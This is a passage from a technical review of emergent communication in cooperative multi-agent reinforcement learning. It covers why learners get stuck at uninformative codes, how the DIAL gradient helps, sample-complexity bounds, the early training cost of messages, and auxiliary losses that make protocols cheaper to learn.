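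With more than two states, learners can also settle on a code that is only partly informative. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) studies a simple learning rule. The sender has an urn for each state, which starts with one ball per signal. The receiver has an urn for each signal, which starts with one ball per action. Each draws a ball at random from the urn for the state or signal it observes, acts on it and puts it back. If the receiver's action matches the state, both add another ball of the same kind to the urn they used, which makes those choices more likely.

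An earlier proof showed that with two equally likely states, two signals and two actions, this rule eventually produces a perfect code. Hu and colleagues allowed any number of states and signals. They proved that the expected payoff rises on average and converges, but also that the rule has a positive probability of ending at each of many imperfect codes.

At each possible end point, the states and signals form separate groups. In each group, either one state has several signals to itself or several states share one signal. The success rate is the number of groups divided by the number of states. With three states and three signals, state 1 can take two signals while states 2 and 3 share the third, which gives a success rate of 2/3. With eight of each, state 1 could take seven signals while the other seven states share one, which gives a success rate of 1/4, compared with 1/8 for guessing.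 Hu and colleagues don't estimate how likely such bad outcomes are, and the worst ones may be rare.

Eccles and colleagues saw something similar in a larger environment called Treasure Hunt, where a treasure lies at the bottom of one of four tunnels. One agent can find the treasure but can't reach it, and the other can reach it but has to search for it. They communicate with five symbols. The finder often learned to report on only one tunnel, so its partner had to search the rest.

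### How often learners get stuck

Simulations differ on how serious the problem is. In *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026), reinforcement learners that started out babbling eventually learned highly informative messages. In one set of runs, the median final welfare was 0.986 from a babbling start and 0.995 from a fully informative one, where 1 means full revelation. None of the runs reached 1.

Eccles and colleagues got the opposite result with neural networks. A speaker saw an image of a handwritten digit and sent one of 20 symbols to a listener, which saw a different digit and had to name the sum. The two agents learned independently from reward alone. They did not learn to communicate in any of 50 runs, and the final reward stayed at 0.1, which a listener can reach by guessing the speaker's digit.

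They also measured the incentives directly. They computed how much a perfect listener could gain from the current speaker's messages, and how much a perfect speaker could gain over a random one with the current listener. Both gains stayed low throughout training, consistent with the formulas $2s$ and $2l$.

If the ten digits are equally likely, the listener in this game has ten equally good guesses without messages. Since no single silent policy is best, the equilibrium should be unstable by the reasoning above, but fifty runs failed to leave it. With 20 symbols and images to interpret, the early signal was evidently too weak to use within the training time, and any entropy bonus would have weakened it further.

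In Treasure Hunt, 28% of unaided runs learned a useful protocol, meaning that their final reward exceeded 13, the best result of 50 runs without messages. Runs with messages had an average reward of 12.5 overall, but the successful ones averaged 14.7. An average learning curve can therefore look like slow progress when a minority of runs has found a protocol and the rest haven't.

### Why the sender's error averages to zero

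Foerster and colleagues explain in an appendix why RIAL, which learns messages from reward, struggled on their colour-digit game. They use a simpler game with the same structure, which is the exclusive-or game with a reward of $+1$ for a right answer and $-1$ for a wrong one. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the agents' bits and $a_2$ is agent 2's answer, the reward is

$$r = (-1)^{s_1+s_2+a_2}.$$

Write $k=+1$ if agent 2 chooses its own bit and $k=-1$ if it doesn't. The reward is then $(-1)^{s_1}k$.

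Before the agents have a protocol, agent 2 doesn't know $s_1$, so both of its actions earn $+1$ and $-1$ equally often and their values are 0. The sender learns just as little. Whatever it sends, $k$ is equally often $+1$ and $-1$, so its expected error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta Q(s_1,m_1)\big] = Q(s_1,m_1) - \mathbb{E}[r] = 0 - 0 = 0.$$

The sender would also have no reason to prefer either message if agent 2 always chose its own bit instead of acting at random. The reward would be $+1$ for $s_1=0$ and $-1$ for $s_1=1$, whichever message was sent.

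Individual errors are not zero, however, because each reward is $+1$ or $-1$, and each one moves the value of the message just sent. With a learning rate of 0.1, the values keep fluctuating around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.23. RIAL's sender usually picks the message with the higher value, so this noise keeps changing its choice, and the receiver has to learn from an unstable code.

### Why the gradient through the channel survives

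DIAL sends the receiver's error gradient back to the sender through the channel. To see what this changes, let the message be a number $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, and suppose the part of agent 2's value that depends on it is

$$Q_2 = w\,k\,x,$$

where $w$ is a weight that starts small and random. The slope of agent 2's squared error with respect to the message is

$$2\,(Q_2 - r)\,\frac{\partial Q_2}{\partial x} = 2\big(wkx - (-1)^{s_1}k\big)\,wk = 2w\big(wx - (-1)^{s_1}\big).$$

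The $k$ has disappeared because $k^2=1$. Take $w=0.1$, $x=0$ and $s_1=0$:

| Agent 2's choice | Reward | $Q_2-r$ | Slope of $Q_2$ in $x$ | Slope of the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own bit ($k=+1$) | $+1$ | $-1$ | $+0.1$ | $-0.2$ |
| The other bit ($k=-1$) | $-1$ | $+1$ | $-0.1$ | $-0.2$ |

The gradients don't cancel as the rewards do, because the error and the slope change sign together. Training raises $x$ when $s_1=0$ and lowers it when $s_1=1$, where the slope is $+0.2$, so the message begins to encode the bit from the first updates. If $w$ were negative, the sender would learn the opposite code, which works equally well.

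The gradient is also useful before the message changes any action. Suppose agent 2 prefers $a_2=0$ so strongly that a shift of 0.1 can't change its choice. RIAL's sender then earns the same after either message. DIAL's sender still receives the same average slope, because the gradient measures how the message changes agent 2's estimates.

This works only if agent 2's network already responds to the message in a suitable way. If the message raised the values of all actions equally, so that $Q_2=wx$, the rewards would cancel again and the average slope would be $2w^2x$. This slope pushes the message towards zero and carries no information about $s_1$. If $w=0$, the network ignores the message and the gradient is zero.

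Similarly, if $x$ is the same for both values of $s_1$, the average slope of the receiver's error with respect to $w$ is $2wx^2$, so training shrinks $w$ towards zero. DIAL therefore also has the equilibrium in which messages are random and ignored. A network with random starting weights will rarely be exactly at this equilibrium, and DIAL's agents can leave it with much less noise in the signal. But if the sender's messages are uninformative at first, the receiver may learn to ignore them before a code has formed.

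### How many protocols there are

The number of possible policies is another way to see the difficulty. In the light-switch riddle, Foerster and colleagues distinguish three observations per day: a prisoner is outside the room, inside with the bulb off, or inside with it on. After $t$ days it can have any of $3^t$ histories. For each history it has four options, since it can announce or not and leave the bulb on or off. Multiplying over all days up to the last day $T$ gives

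$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} 4^{3^t} = 4^{(3^{T+1}-3)/2}$$

policies for one prisoner. The riddle lasts $T=4n-6$ days for $n$ prisoners, so four prisoners have ten days and each has $4^{88572}$ policies, a number with 53,326 digits. The team has the fourth power of that, $4^{354288}$, which has 213,303 digits. Foerster and colleagues give the first number as the size for $n=4$, but by their own formula it counts the policies of a single agent.

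By the same method, a prisoner without the bulb would have two possible observations and two options each day, which makes $2^{2046}$ policies, a number with 616 digits. The bulb's one bit per day makes the search space far larger, although three prisoners need only that bit to play perfectly.

The count of policies exaggerates the difficulty. A prisoner outside the room can only wait, many of the policies behave identically, and learners don't try policies one at a time. The chance of finding a code at random is more relevant. With two states and two signals, 2 of the 16 possible pairs of sender and receiver rules work perfectly. With eight of each, only about 1 pair in 7 billion does. A learner can still improve by getting one state right and then another, but this can also leave it with one of the partial codes.

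### What learning theory guarantees

Sample complexity is the number of samples that is enough to find a good policy with high probability. For cooperating agents, the computation can also be hard. Liu and Zhang show that computing even an approximate equilibrium is PSPACE-hard if the agents share information but their observations are not informative enough, or if their observations are informative but they share nothing. An efficient algorithm is therefore unlikely to exist in general without both informative observations and information sharing.

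Their requirement on observations applies to the team as a whole. If $b$ and $b'$ are two beliefs about the hidden state and $\mathbb{O}$ is the table of observation probabilities, then

$$\lVert \mathbb{O}^\top b - \mathbb{O}^\top b' \rVert_1 \;\ge\; \gamma\,\lVert b - b' \rVert_1$$

for some $\gamma>0$. (Here $\gamma$ is not the discount factor.) Two different beliefs must lead to noticeably different observations. A sensor that shows the true state 80% of the time and a random state otherwise has $\gamma=0.8$.

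Sharing must follow a suitable fixed pattern. For example, every agent might receive all observations and actions with a delay of one step. Under these conditions, a learner can find an approximate equilibrium with a number of samples of the order of

$$(AO)^{\,C\gamma^{-4}\log\frac{SHO}{\gamma\epsilon}}\,\log\frac1\delta.$$

$S$, $A$ and $O$ are the numbers of states, joint actions and joint observations, $H$ is the episode length, $\epsilon$ is the allowed error, $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure and $C$ is a constant. When observations are informative, old ones soon stop mattering, so agents need to remember only a recent stretch of shared history. The formula's exponent reflects the length of that stretch, and the learner has to explore the possible histories of that length.

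This quasi-polynomial bound is still very large. For two agents with two actions and two observations each, two states, ten steps, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.8$, the first factor is about $2\times10^{20}$ even with $C=1$. At $\gamma=0.5$, it is about $10^{142}$. These are upper bounds on the number of samples needed, so a practical learner may need far fewer.

The guarantee is also limited for a team, since an equilibrium only means that no agent can gain much by changing its policy alone. Random messages that every agent ignores satisfy that definition. Finding the best joint policy requires a joint maximisation at each step, which is NP-hard even for two agents, so Liu and Zhang add conditions. For example, they require that only one agent affects the state at each step and that rewards add up across agents, or that the agents' private information is nested, so that each agent knows everything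 the one below it knows.

### When agents choose what to share

Liu and colleagues, whose agents also decide what to share and pay for it, split each step in two. In the communication half, agents choose what to share and receive the cost as a negative reward. In the control half, they act and receive the normal reward. The result is an ordinary Dec-POMDP with twice as many steps. Quasi-polynomial sample complexity then requires the following:

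- The team's combined observations are informative, as above.
- Some sharing happens automatically. Whenever one agent's action affects what another agent later knows, the second agent also knows what the first knew when it acted.
- Agents decide what to share from common information only, a condition that can cost return, as the exclusive-or game showed.
- Actions with no effect on the state stay out of what agents share and remember.
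- If any one agent's observations are left out, those of the others can still distinguish any two beliefs about the state.
- The joint decision at each control step is solvable in polynomial time.

Liu and colleagues prove that dropping any one of the second through fifth conditions while keeping the other three makes the problem NP-hard or PSPACE-hard.

They also tested their algorithms on two small benchmarks with 20 random seeds. In both, the agents automatically shared everything with a delay of one step, and could pay to share more without the delay. On one of them, a 3 × 3 grid, the average returns were:

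| Episode length | Only the automatic sharing | Chosen sharing, after a cost of 0.01 per item | Everything shared at once, free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 1.03 | 0.15 |

In ten-step episodes, the team that shared everything earned about a fifth of what the team with only automatic sharing did. Free information can't lower the best possible return, so the shortfall must come from learning or from the algorithm's approximations. Sharing more information creates more shared histories to learn about, and their number grows quickly with episode length. But on the other benchmark, Dectiger, full sharing was best at every length.

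### How far this is from deep learning practice

The joint exploration problem doesn't arise in these theorems. In both papers, agents share parts of their actual history, so they don't have to work out what a symbol means. In the second, they also choose which parts to send. This is closer to MASIA, whose agents broadcast raw observations, than to RIAL or DIAL. An agent may still need a long time to learn how to use what it receives, but the messages have meaning from the start.

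The other assumptions are also far from common practice. Most deep learning experiments have no automatic sharing, so the second condition will often fail. The algorithms work with sets of observations small enough to list, whereas a 28 × 28 grey image with 256 brightness levels has $256^{784}$ possible values. In deep learning, each agent also chooses its messages based on its own private history, which breaks the third condition.

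Hardness results describe the worst case, though, and practical tasks can be much easier. DIAL solved the three-prisoner riddle within 5,000 episodes, even though its agents share nothing automatically and have to invent a meaning for the light bulb. The theory can explain why some structure is necessary, but neither paper bounds the number of samples agents need to learn what their messages mean, or to overtake a team that doesn't communicate.

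## How large is the early cost, and when is it paid back?

Theory sets no limit on how long a team with messages needs to overtake a silent one, so experiments have to show how far it lags early in training. Before deep learning, Tan (1993) asked in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Independent vs. Cooperative Agents* whether cooperating agents outperform independent ones and what disadvantages cooperation has.

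Tan's hunters chase prey that move at random on a grid. Each hunter learns a table of Q-values and senses only the relative position of the closest prey in its field of view. It gets a reward for a capture and a small penalty for every move without one. Everything the hunters tell one another has a fixed meaning, so they don't have to invent a code. Any slow start in these experiments comes from learning to use the extra information. Agents that learn to communicate face this difficulty as well as the joint exploration problem.

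### Three ways for hunters to cooperate

Hunters can share what they currently see. Tan first added a scout that can't capture prey. It moves at random and reports each move and sensation to a single hunter, which tracks the scout's position to work out where the reported prey is. The hunter uses the scout's report only when it sees no prey itself. With a scout, the hunter needed fewer steps per capture in training and in later tests, and its advantage grew with the scout's range of sight.

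Tan then let two hunters scout for each other at three ranges of sight. At the longest range, they did better than independent hunters in both training and tests. At the middle range, they did equally well in training and better in tests. At the shortest range, they did worse in training and no better in tests. According to Tan, a short-sighted hunter couldn't stay with a prey long enough for its partner to learn to catch up. The channel and the learning rule were the same at every range, so whether messages slowed training depended on how useful the reports were.

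Hunters can also share what they have learned. In this experiment each hunter could capture the prey alone, and Tan tried several forms of sharing:

- Both hunters use and update a single table of Q-values.
- Each hunter keeps its own table, and they average the tables every 10, 50 or 200 steps.
- A hunter that captures a prey sends its partner the whole episode, and the partner replays it as if it were its own experience.
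- Both hunters receive episodes from an expert that always takes the shortest path to the prey.

All of these sped up learning over the first 500 trials, and the expert's episodes helped most, but none changed the final level. That fits the theory, because the hunters shared only during training and afterwards had no more information than independent hunters. Using one table for both hunters is an early form of parameter sharing.

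The amount of traffic differs a lot between these schemes. A hunter that sees two cells in every direction can sense a prey in 25 relative positions or see none, which makes 26 states, and with four moves its table has 104 values. At 32 bits per value, averaging the tables every 10 steps takes about 333 bits per step, and averaging them every 200 steps takes about 17. If one hunter keeps the table for both, its partner only has to report a sensation, a move and a reward, which takes about 8 bits per step.

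The slow start came from the joint task, where a capture now needed two hunters on or next to the same prey. There were two prey on the grid, and independent hunters, which couldn't tell whether a partner was nearby, each learned to walk straight towards one. They succeeded if they picked the same prey and lost reward if they didn't, so their performance kept fluctuating.

Tan compared independent hunters with two other teams. Passively observing hunters also sensed their partner's position when the partner was in view, but sent nothing. Mutual-scouting hunters also sent each other their sensations and locations. The passive observers started slower than the independent hunters, overtook them early in a run of 10,000 trials, and ended with far fewer steps per capture. The mutual scouts started slower still, later overtook the passive observers, and finished best. Tan writes that such partners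 ["may learn slowly in the beginning"](Tan).

A larger table explains the slow start. A hunter that sees two cells in every direction has 26 states when it senses only prey. If it also senses its partner, which can be in any of 25 positions or out of view, it has 26 × 26 = 676. Trying every move in every state equally often would take 26 times as much experience. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of partners. Neural networks generalise between similar states, so they don't need the full increase in experience, but a longer input still gives them more to learn.

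On the joint task, the passive observers sent no messages but still did far better than the independent hunters, so the effect of messages is only the difference between the passive observers and the mutual scouts. The charts for this task show typical single runs instead of averages, so the crossing points are approximate. They also plot results against trials, each of which lasts until a capture. A slow team uses more steps per trial, so these charts understate the extra training steps it needs early on.

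### Three measures of the cost

Steps to a threshold is the number of environment steps a learner needs before its return reaches a chosen level. The crossing point is the number of steps after which the learner with messages stays ahead of the one without. The area under the curve is the total return collected over training:

$$A(T) = \int_0^T R(t)\,dt$$

where $R(t)$ is the return after $t$ steps. The learner with messages breaks even when its area catches up with that of the silent learner, which always happens after the crossing point if it started behind.

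Suppose a silent learner's return rises evenly from 0 to 0.6 by 1 million steps and stays there, while the return of a learner with messages rises evenly from 0 to 0.9 by 3 million steps and stays there. With $T$ in millions of steps, the curves cross when $0.3T = 0.6$, at 2 million steps. By then the silent learner has a cumulative return of 0.9 and the learner with messages has 0.6, a shortfall of 0.3. The learner with messages recovers 0.15 of this between 2 and 3 million steps, as its lead grows from 0 to 0.3. At a steady lead of 0.3, it recovers the remaining 0.15 in another half million steps, so the cumulative returns are equal at 3.5 million steps.

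Which learner reaches a threshold in fewer steps depends on the threshold. The learner without messages reaches 0.3 after 0.5 million steps, and the learner with messages reaches it after 1 million. At a threshold of 0.8, the learner with messages needs about 2.7 million steps, and the one without messages never gets there. A paper that reports a single threshold should therefore give the reason for choosing that level.

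The right measure depends on where training takes place. If robots learn while doing real work, low returns during training are a real loss, so the break-even point matters. In a simulator, poor early episodes do no harm, so the more useful measure is the crossing point, which shows how much training is needed before messages are worth having.

The break-even point also depends heavily on how well agents can do without messages. If the learner with messages is unchanged but the silent one levels off at 0.2 after a third of a million steps, the curves cross at about 0.7 million steps instead of 2 million. The learner with messages then breaks even at about 1.1 million steps instead of 3.5 million.

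Real crossing points are noisier than the one in the example. If each average return has a standard error of 0.05, the gap between the two has a standard error of about 0.07. The gap in the example grows by 0.3 per million steps where the returns cross, so the crossing point has a standard error of about 240,000 steps.

An average can also hide the runs in which a team with messages overtakes a silent one. Suppose half the runs with messages jump to 1.0 and the other half stay at 0. Their average never exceeds 0.5, so it never reaches a silent team's 0.6, although half the runs overtook it. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (Chauhan and Bera, 2026) includes a task whose results also fell into two clusters. Two simulated robot arms hold a bar, and only one agent knows where the bar should go. That agent can send 2 bits per decision. Over 25 seeds, the average success rate was 0.562 with learned messages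 and 0.494 without, which is not a significant difference. Because of the clusters, the paper also reports the average of the middle half of the runs, which was 0.482 with messages and 0.368 without. It would help if papers also gave the share of runs that overtake the silent team and the step at which each one does.

### Learning curves from several benchmarks

Papers rarely give a number for when communicating agents overtake silent ones, and they compare their methods with different baselines. *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (Lin, Huh and colleagues, 2021) compares silent agents with agents that learn messages from reward, and with agents whose messages come from a network trained to reconstruct the sender's observation. In its CIFAR Game, two agents each see a photograph and have five steps to tell each other what it shows. The silent pair and the pair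 that learned messages from reward both stayed close to random guessing throughout training.

In FindGoal, three agents look for a goal on a 15 × 15 grid with obstacles. All teams could solve it, so Lin and colleagues measured how many steps they took. Silent teams needed 169 steps, teams with messages learned from reward needed 185, and teams with reconstruction messages needed 104. The 95% intervals for the first two were about ±25 steps, so the difference between them isn't good evidence that learning messages from reward did harm. But learning them this way gave no visible benefit by the end of training either.

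Some papers compare one kind of message with another. In *Learning Efficient Multi-agent Communication* (2019), QMIX agents fight small StarCraft battles of three or eight marines a side. Agents with compressed messages started training level with or behind agents that could send without limit, then overtook them. Because both groups communicate, this shows the early cost of compressing messages, not of communicating.

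*Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* includes a cooperative game in which only one agent knows whether the right answer is left or right. Each agent earns 1 if both choose correctly, and otherwise each loses 0.1. Without communication, the other agent has to guess, so the pair's combined reward can average at most 0.9. A pair that shares the answer earns 2. Agents that couldn't communicate didn't learn to cooperate. Pairs that treated messages as actions did well, but they learned more slowly and reached lower final returns than pairs whose messages came from a network trained to predict observations.

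*Learning to cooperate* (Kajić, Aygün and Precup, 2020) compares sender-receiver pairs with a single Q-learner on a 5 × 5 grid. In each pair, the sender sees the goal and sends one symbol at the start, and the receiver has to walk to the goal. The single Q-learner sees the goal directly, which makes it a version of the full-observation ceiling. In four of the five layouts, the pairs often converged faster than the single learner.

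The table collects these results and some from earlier sections. A dash means that the comparison rests on scores from the end of training.

| Task and method | Compared with | Early in training | Crossing point | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint hunt with two prey, mutual scouts (Tan) | Independent hunters | Slower | Early in a run of 10,000 trials | Far fewer steps per capture |
| Short-sighted mutual scouts (Tan) | Independent hunters | Slower | None | No difference in tests |
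| Shared policies or episodes (Tan) | Independent hunters | Faster | None | No difference |
| Switch riddle with three prisoners, DIAL (Zaiem and Bennequin) | DDRQN, which signals by ordinary actions | About 1,000 episodes, against 20,000 | None | No difference |
| Two colossi against 64 zerglings, MARC (Pina and colleagues) | Silent QMIX and VDN | Faster | None | Higher win rate |
| CIFAR Game, messages learned from reward (Lin and colleagues) | Silent pair | No difference | None | Reward 0.10, against 0.08 |
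| Left-or-right game, predictive messages (*Reward-Independent Messaging*) | Messages as actions | Faster | None | Higher reward |
| Marine battles, compressed messages (*Learning Efficient Multi-agent Communication*) | QMIX with unlimited messages | Level or behind | Partway through training | Better |
| Navigation on a 5 × 5 grid (Kajić and colleagues) | One learner that sees the goal | Faster in four of five layouts | None | About equal |
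| Robot arms with a bar, 2 learned bits (Chauhan and Bera) | Silent team | – | Not by the end | 0.56, against 0.49 (not significant) |
| SMACv2 Protoss, T2MAC with QMIX (Zhao and colleagues) | Silent QMIX | – | Not within 10 million steps | 50% wins, against 69% |

Agents with messages started slower and finished better than agents without them only in Tan's joint hunt, where the messages had designed meanings. In the other rows with a silent team for comparison, learned messages either helped early or hadn't helped by the end. These results don't show that the slow start is rare, because researchers tend to publish new methods on tasks where those methods win, and a run that ends before a protocol overtakes the silent team can't show whether it would have done so later. T2MAC, for example, might have passed silent QMIX after 10 million steps or stayed below it.

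An early gap can also be hard to see because every team starts out acting mostly at random. Pina and colleagues reduce the share of random moves from 100% to 5% over 50,000 episodes. When half of all moves are random, two agents both follow their learned policies on only a quarter of steps. Even a perfect message then helps little in a task that needs two agents to act together. A shorter exploration schedule could move the point where the learning curves cross without any change to the messages.

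### Fast starts and slow starts

Messages seem to help early when silent agents have little room to improve. Silent cars without vision can do little on the junction that Singh and colleagues used, and a silent pair in the left-or-right game can't earn more than 0.9. Communicating agents can easily overtake a silent team that stops improving almost immediately, as in the example where the silent team levelled off at 0.2. But in Tan's joint hunt and in most StarCraft battles, silent agents can learn something useful while the others are still learning to use messages.

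It also helps if the receiver already understands the messages or if they provide extra training. Tan's shared episodes doubled each hunter's experience, and MARC adds its prediction goal. A sender that learns its symbols from reward alone has neither advantage, and the weak early signal described in the last section slows its learning.

How often messages arrive may also matter. *Generalizing Emergent Communication* (2020) trained a sender to guide a receiver to an object in a small set of rooms, with a fixed interval between messages. Messages helped substantially at short intervals, but the benefit shrank as the intervals grew. The sender learned from the receiver's own estimates of how well it was doing, and the paper suggests that the receiver had difficulty estimating this accurately over long intervals.

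A message can also make the receiver's problem larger or smaller. Tan's partners had to learn about many more states, while the receiver on Kajić's grid may have had fewer to learn. The empty layout has 24 possible goals, but eight symbols are enough to send the receiver along a shortest path to any of them. A receiver that has to learn one route per symbol faces 25 × 8 = 200 combinations of position and instruction, against 25 × 24 = 600 combinations of position and goal for a learner that sees the goal. Kajić and colleagues suggest that the pairs started faster because the single learner wasn't tuned well enough. That is probably a better explanation than the smaller problem, since the pairs had no advantage in the empty layout.

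### What belongs in the training budget

A crossing point is reliable only if all training steps are counted, and pretraining steps are easy to leave out. Chauhan and Bera tested whether the arms' learned channel failed because it couldn't hold a useful code or because training couldn't find one. They took the receiver from a team trained with a scripted sender and started a new run with it. Success rose to 0.857, against 0.562 from a cold start, so the channel could hold a useful code. The result is sound as a diagnosis but would be misleading as a measure of sample efficiency, because the warm-started run's 15 million steps came on top of 15 million earlier ones. A fair comparison would be a cold-started team trained for 30 million steps. The scripted sender also required someone who already knew what was worth communicating.

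In the worked example, suppose 1 million steps of pretraining let the returns of the learner with messages rise twice as fast. Its chart would show a crossing at 1 million steps instead of 2 million, but the total including pretraining would still be 2 million.

Pretraining can reduce total training steps if several tasks reuse it. In *Generalizing Emergent Communication*, most agents pretrained with messages were later more sample-efficient than agents pretrained without them. If pretraining takes 10 million steps and saves 2 million on each later task, there is a net saving from the sixth task onward.

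Tuning multiplies the number of training steps again. Kajić and colleagues tried four learning rates, four exploration rates for the sender and four for the receiver, and kept the best combination. That makes 64 settings for a pair, or 1.28 billion steps at 20 million each. A single learner has no sender to tune, so the same search gives it only 16 settings, a quarter as many chances to find a good run. Their analysis covers about 180,000 experiments, or about 3.6 trillion steps, which is practical on a 5 × 5 grid but not in StarCraft.

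Zhao and colleagues trained all five of their settings, from no communication to full observation, for the same 10 million steps on each SMACv2 map, and a run took about 48 hours. Three learning algorithms, five settings and three maps make 45 runs, or about 90 days of running time for one seed before dividing the work among their four graphics cards. Equal budgets make the final scores comparable, but those scores don't show whether a method that ended behind was still catching up. Finding out would take learning curves and a longer run.

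Equal steps don't take equal time either. On one StarCraft map, MUTE took about a third longer to train than silent QMIX. In the worked example, the communicating learner reaches the crossing point at 2 million steps, and at that ratio the silent learner could have taken 2.7 million steps in the same time. The silent learner has levelled off by then, so the extra steps don't help it. If it were still improving, the crossing would come even later. Step count is usually the better measure for robots, because each step takes real time and may cause wear, while computing hours are usually better for a fast simulator.

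Stopping training too early for a baseline without messages makes messages look more useful than they are. With half the training budget, MAPPO would have reached 42% on Corridor instead of 77%, and its tie with MUTE would have looked like a clear win for messages. The baseline's learning curve should be flat before anyone measures the final gap.

But a flat learning curve doesn't always mean that a silent team has reached its best possible return. In Lin and colleagues' RedBlueDoors, two agents have to open a red door and then a blue one, and opening the blue one first ends the episode with no reward. A single agent could open both doors in order, so a silent team can in principle earn the full reward of 1. The silent teams averaged 0.12. The teams with reconstruction messages averaged 0.98 and learned an optimal strategy "after 150k of training". That is a large gain in learning, but it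 doesn't show how much later a silent team might have caught up.

Chauhan and Bera handled this problem well in another task, where a drone sees which of four sectors holds a goal and a ground vehicle has to drive there. The silent learners scored 0.000 because they had settled for collecting the smaller rewards for partial progress. A scripted vehicle that received no messages scored 0.242, about what guessing one of the four sectors would give. Chauhan and Bera therefore measured the learned channel's gain from 0.242 instead of 0, which reduced the gain from 0.98 to 0.74.

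## Which changes to training make a protocol cheaper to learn?

Early in training, a sender gains little by signaling because receivers ignore its messages, and a receiver gains little by listening because the messages don't yet carry useful information. A penalty for sending can stop agents from communicating before they have learned how. Most remedies address one of these problems, and they differ in how much the designer must already know about the task, from almost nothing to a description of every input.

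### Giving each agent a reason to start alone

Eccles and colleagues start with RIAL, in which agents learn messages from reward alone, and add one training loss for the sender and another for the receiver. Each agent computes its loss from its own behaviour, so it doesn't need access to its teammate's network.

The sender's loss encourages different messages in different situations. The mutual information between a message $m$ and the sender's history $x$ measures this:

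$$I(m,x) = H(m) - H(m\mid x)$$

$H(m)$ is the overall entropy of the messages, and $H(m\mid x)$ is their entropy given the history. On the two-goal grid, suppose agent 1 sees the upper goal half the time and the lower goal the other half. If it always sends 1 for upper and 0 for lower, the mutual information is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If it always sends the same symbol, or picks one at random, the mutual information is 0.

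Maximising this quantity directly gave poor solutions. Its best policies are deterministic, and the slope of the entropy is infinite there. A sender with two symbols can also switch from one to the other only by passing through a stage where it picks between them at random, which the objective penalises. Eccles and colleagues therefore aim for a moderate amount of randomness:

$$L_{ps} = -\lambda\, H(\bar\pi_M) + \mathbb{E}\big[(H(m\mid x) - H_{\text{target}})^2\big]$$

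Here $\bar\pi_M$ is the sender's average message policy and $\lambda$ is a weight. The usual target is about half the maximum entropy. With two symbols, a sender meets this target by using one symbol 89% of the time in a given situation and the other 11%.

The small game from two sections ago shows why this helps. The receiver's incentive to listen is $2s$, where $s$ is how far the sender's accuracy exceeds one half. The incentive is 0.02 at $s=0.01$ but 0.78 at $s=0.39$, when the sender's bit matches the state 89% of the time. That accuracy would also exceed the 80% threshold in the lopsided version of the game, below which messages aren't worth following.

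The receiver's loss encourages it to act differently after different messages:

$$L_{pl} = -\sum_a \big|\,\pi_A(a\mid x) - \bar\pi_A(a\mid x')\,\big|$$

where $x'$ is the receiver's history with the messages removed, and $\bar\pi_A$ is a learned estimate of how it acts on average without them. If agent 2 goes down 90% of the time after a 1 and 50% of the time on average, the loss is $-0.8$. If it ignores the message, the loss is 0.

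Neither loss measures whether communication is useful, and most policies that minimise them earn little reward. The losses only need to get the agents using the channel, after which the ordinary reward can improve the protocol. The table shows the percentage of the 50 runs per setting that still failed. A digit-sum run failed if its final reward was 0.2 or lower, and a Treasure Hunt run failed if it didn't beat the best of 50 silent runs.

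| Extra loss | Digit sum, failed (%) | Treasure Hunt, failed (%) | Treasure Hunt, average reward of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 72 | 12.5 |
| Signalling | 2 | 16 | 14.2 |
| Listening | 12 | 36 | 13.9 |
| Both | 0 | 6 | 15.1 |

The order in which the agents' incentives grew in the digit game supports the explanation. The receiver's possible gain from using the channel rose before the sender's with the signalling loss, and after it with the listening loss. The listening loss helped less in both games, probably because most ways of reacting to a meaningless message are harmful.

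Someone who needs one working Treasure Hunt protocol would have to train 3.6 teams on average without the losses, and about 1.1 with both. The protocols improved less, with successful runs averaging 15.4 with both losses and 14.7 with neither. In the median run with both, the finder still reported on only the rightmost tunnel, but its partner did act on the reports. When Eccles and colleagues replaced the messages with the symbol for that tunnel, the partner reached it in 36 steps on average instead of 101.

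All 50 digit-sum runs that rewarded the sender for influencing the receiver failed, and the same kind of reward brought no significant improvement in Treasure Hunt. A sender can influence a receiver with messages that don't depend on anything the sender has seen, so the reward doesn't encourage informative messages. On the two-goal grid, Hill and colleagues also tried rewarding messages that changed the teammate's value estimate. A large reward destabilised learning of the main task, and a small one had no effect.

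### Training messages to describe the world

If a separate objective determines what messages contain, the sender doesn't need a receiver that already listens. MARL-CPC, the method in *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trains each agent to reconstruct its own observation from everyone's messages. Agent $i$ maximises

$$J_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\log P_{\theta_i}(x_i\mid \mathbf m)\big] - D_{KL}\big(Q_{\phi_i}(m_i\mid x_i)\,\|\,P(m_i)\big)$$

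where $x_i$ is its observation, $\mathbf m$ holds all the messages, $Q_{\phi_i}$ is the network that writes its message, and $P_{\theta_i}$ is its decoder. The prior $P(m_i)$ gives every symbol the same probability. Each agent sends gradients only through its own message, so the method needs neither parameter sharing nor gradients between agents.

The objective doesn't guarantee informative messages, and its incentive to communicate depends on the form of the decoder. Suppose an agent sees one of two equally likely observations and has two symbols. A perfect code scores 0 for reconstruction and $-0.69$ for the divergence term, while random messages score $-0.69$ and 0, so the totals are equal. But if the observation is a vector such as $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$ and the decoder predicts each entry separately, random messages score $-1.39$ for reconstruction, so the perfect code has the higher total.

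Agents trained with MARL-CPC learned to communicate even when the sender had nothing to gain. In one version of the left-or-right game, each agent earns 1 for its own correct answer and loses 0.1 for a wrong one. A silent pair can average 1.45 in total, because the uninformed agent has to guess, while a pair that shares the answer earns 2. Agents that treated messages as actions stayed at the silent pair's level, and MARL-CPC agents came close to 2.

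In another game, one agent sees where a reward is buried on a 4 × 4 grid, and the other must walk there and dig, but only the digger earns the reward. MARL-CPC clearly beat both a pair that sent no messages and a pair that treated messages as actions, over 3 million steps and ten runs. This is good evidence that the sender no longer depends on an attentive receiver. But the task suits the method well, since the sender sees only what the digger needs to know, and 20 symbols are more than enough to name 16 cells. An agent with a more cluttered view might use its symbols on details that no teammate needs.

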